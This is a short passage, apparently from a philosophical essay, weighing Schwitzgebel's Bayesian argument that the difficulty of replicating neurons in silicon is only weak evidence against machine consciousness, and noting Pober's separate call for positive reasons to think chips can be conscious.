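Schwitzgebel therefore considers the failure "at best very weak evidence" that silicon can't support consciousness, and Bayes' rule supports his view. Neurons are so intricate that we should expect them to be nearly impossible to copy in silicon, whether or not some quite different silicon system could have experiences. Since the difficulty is about equally likely on both hypotheses, it should hardly change anyone's mind. Pober's caution about computer chips doesn't depend on this difficulty, since he wants a positive reason to think that they can realize consciousness.
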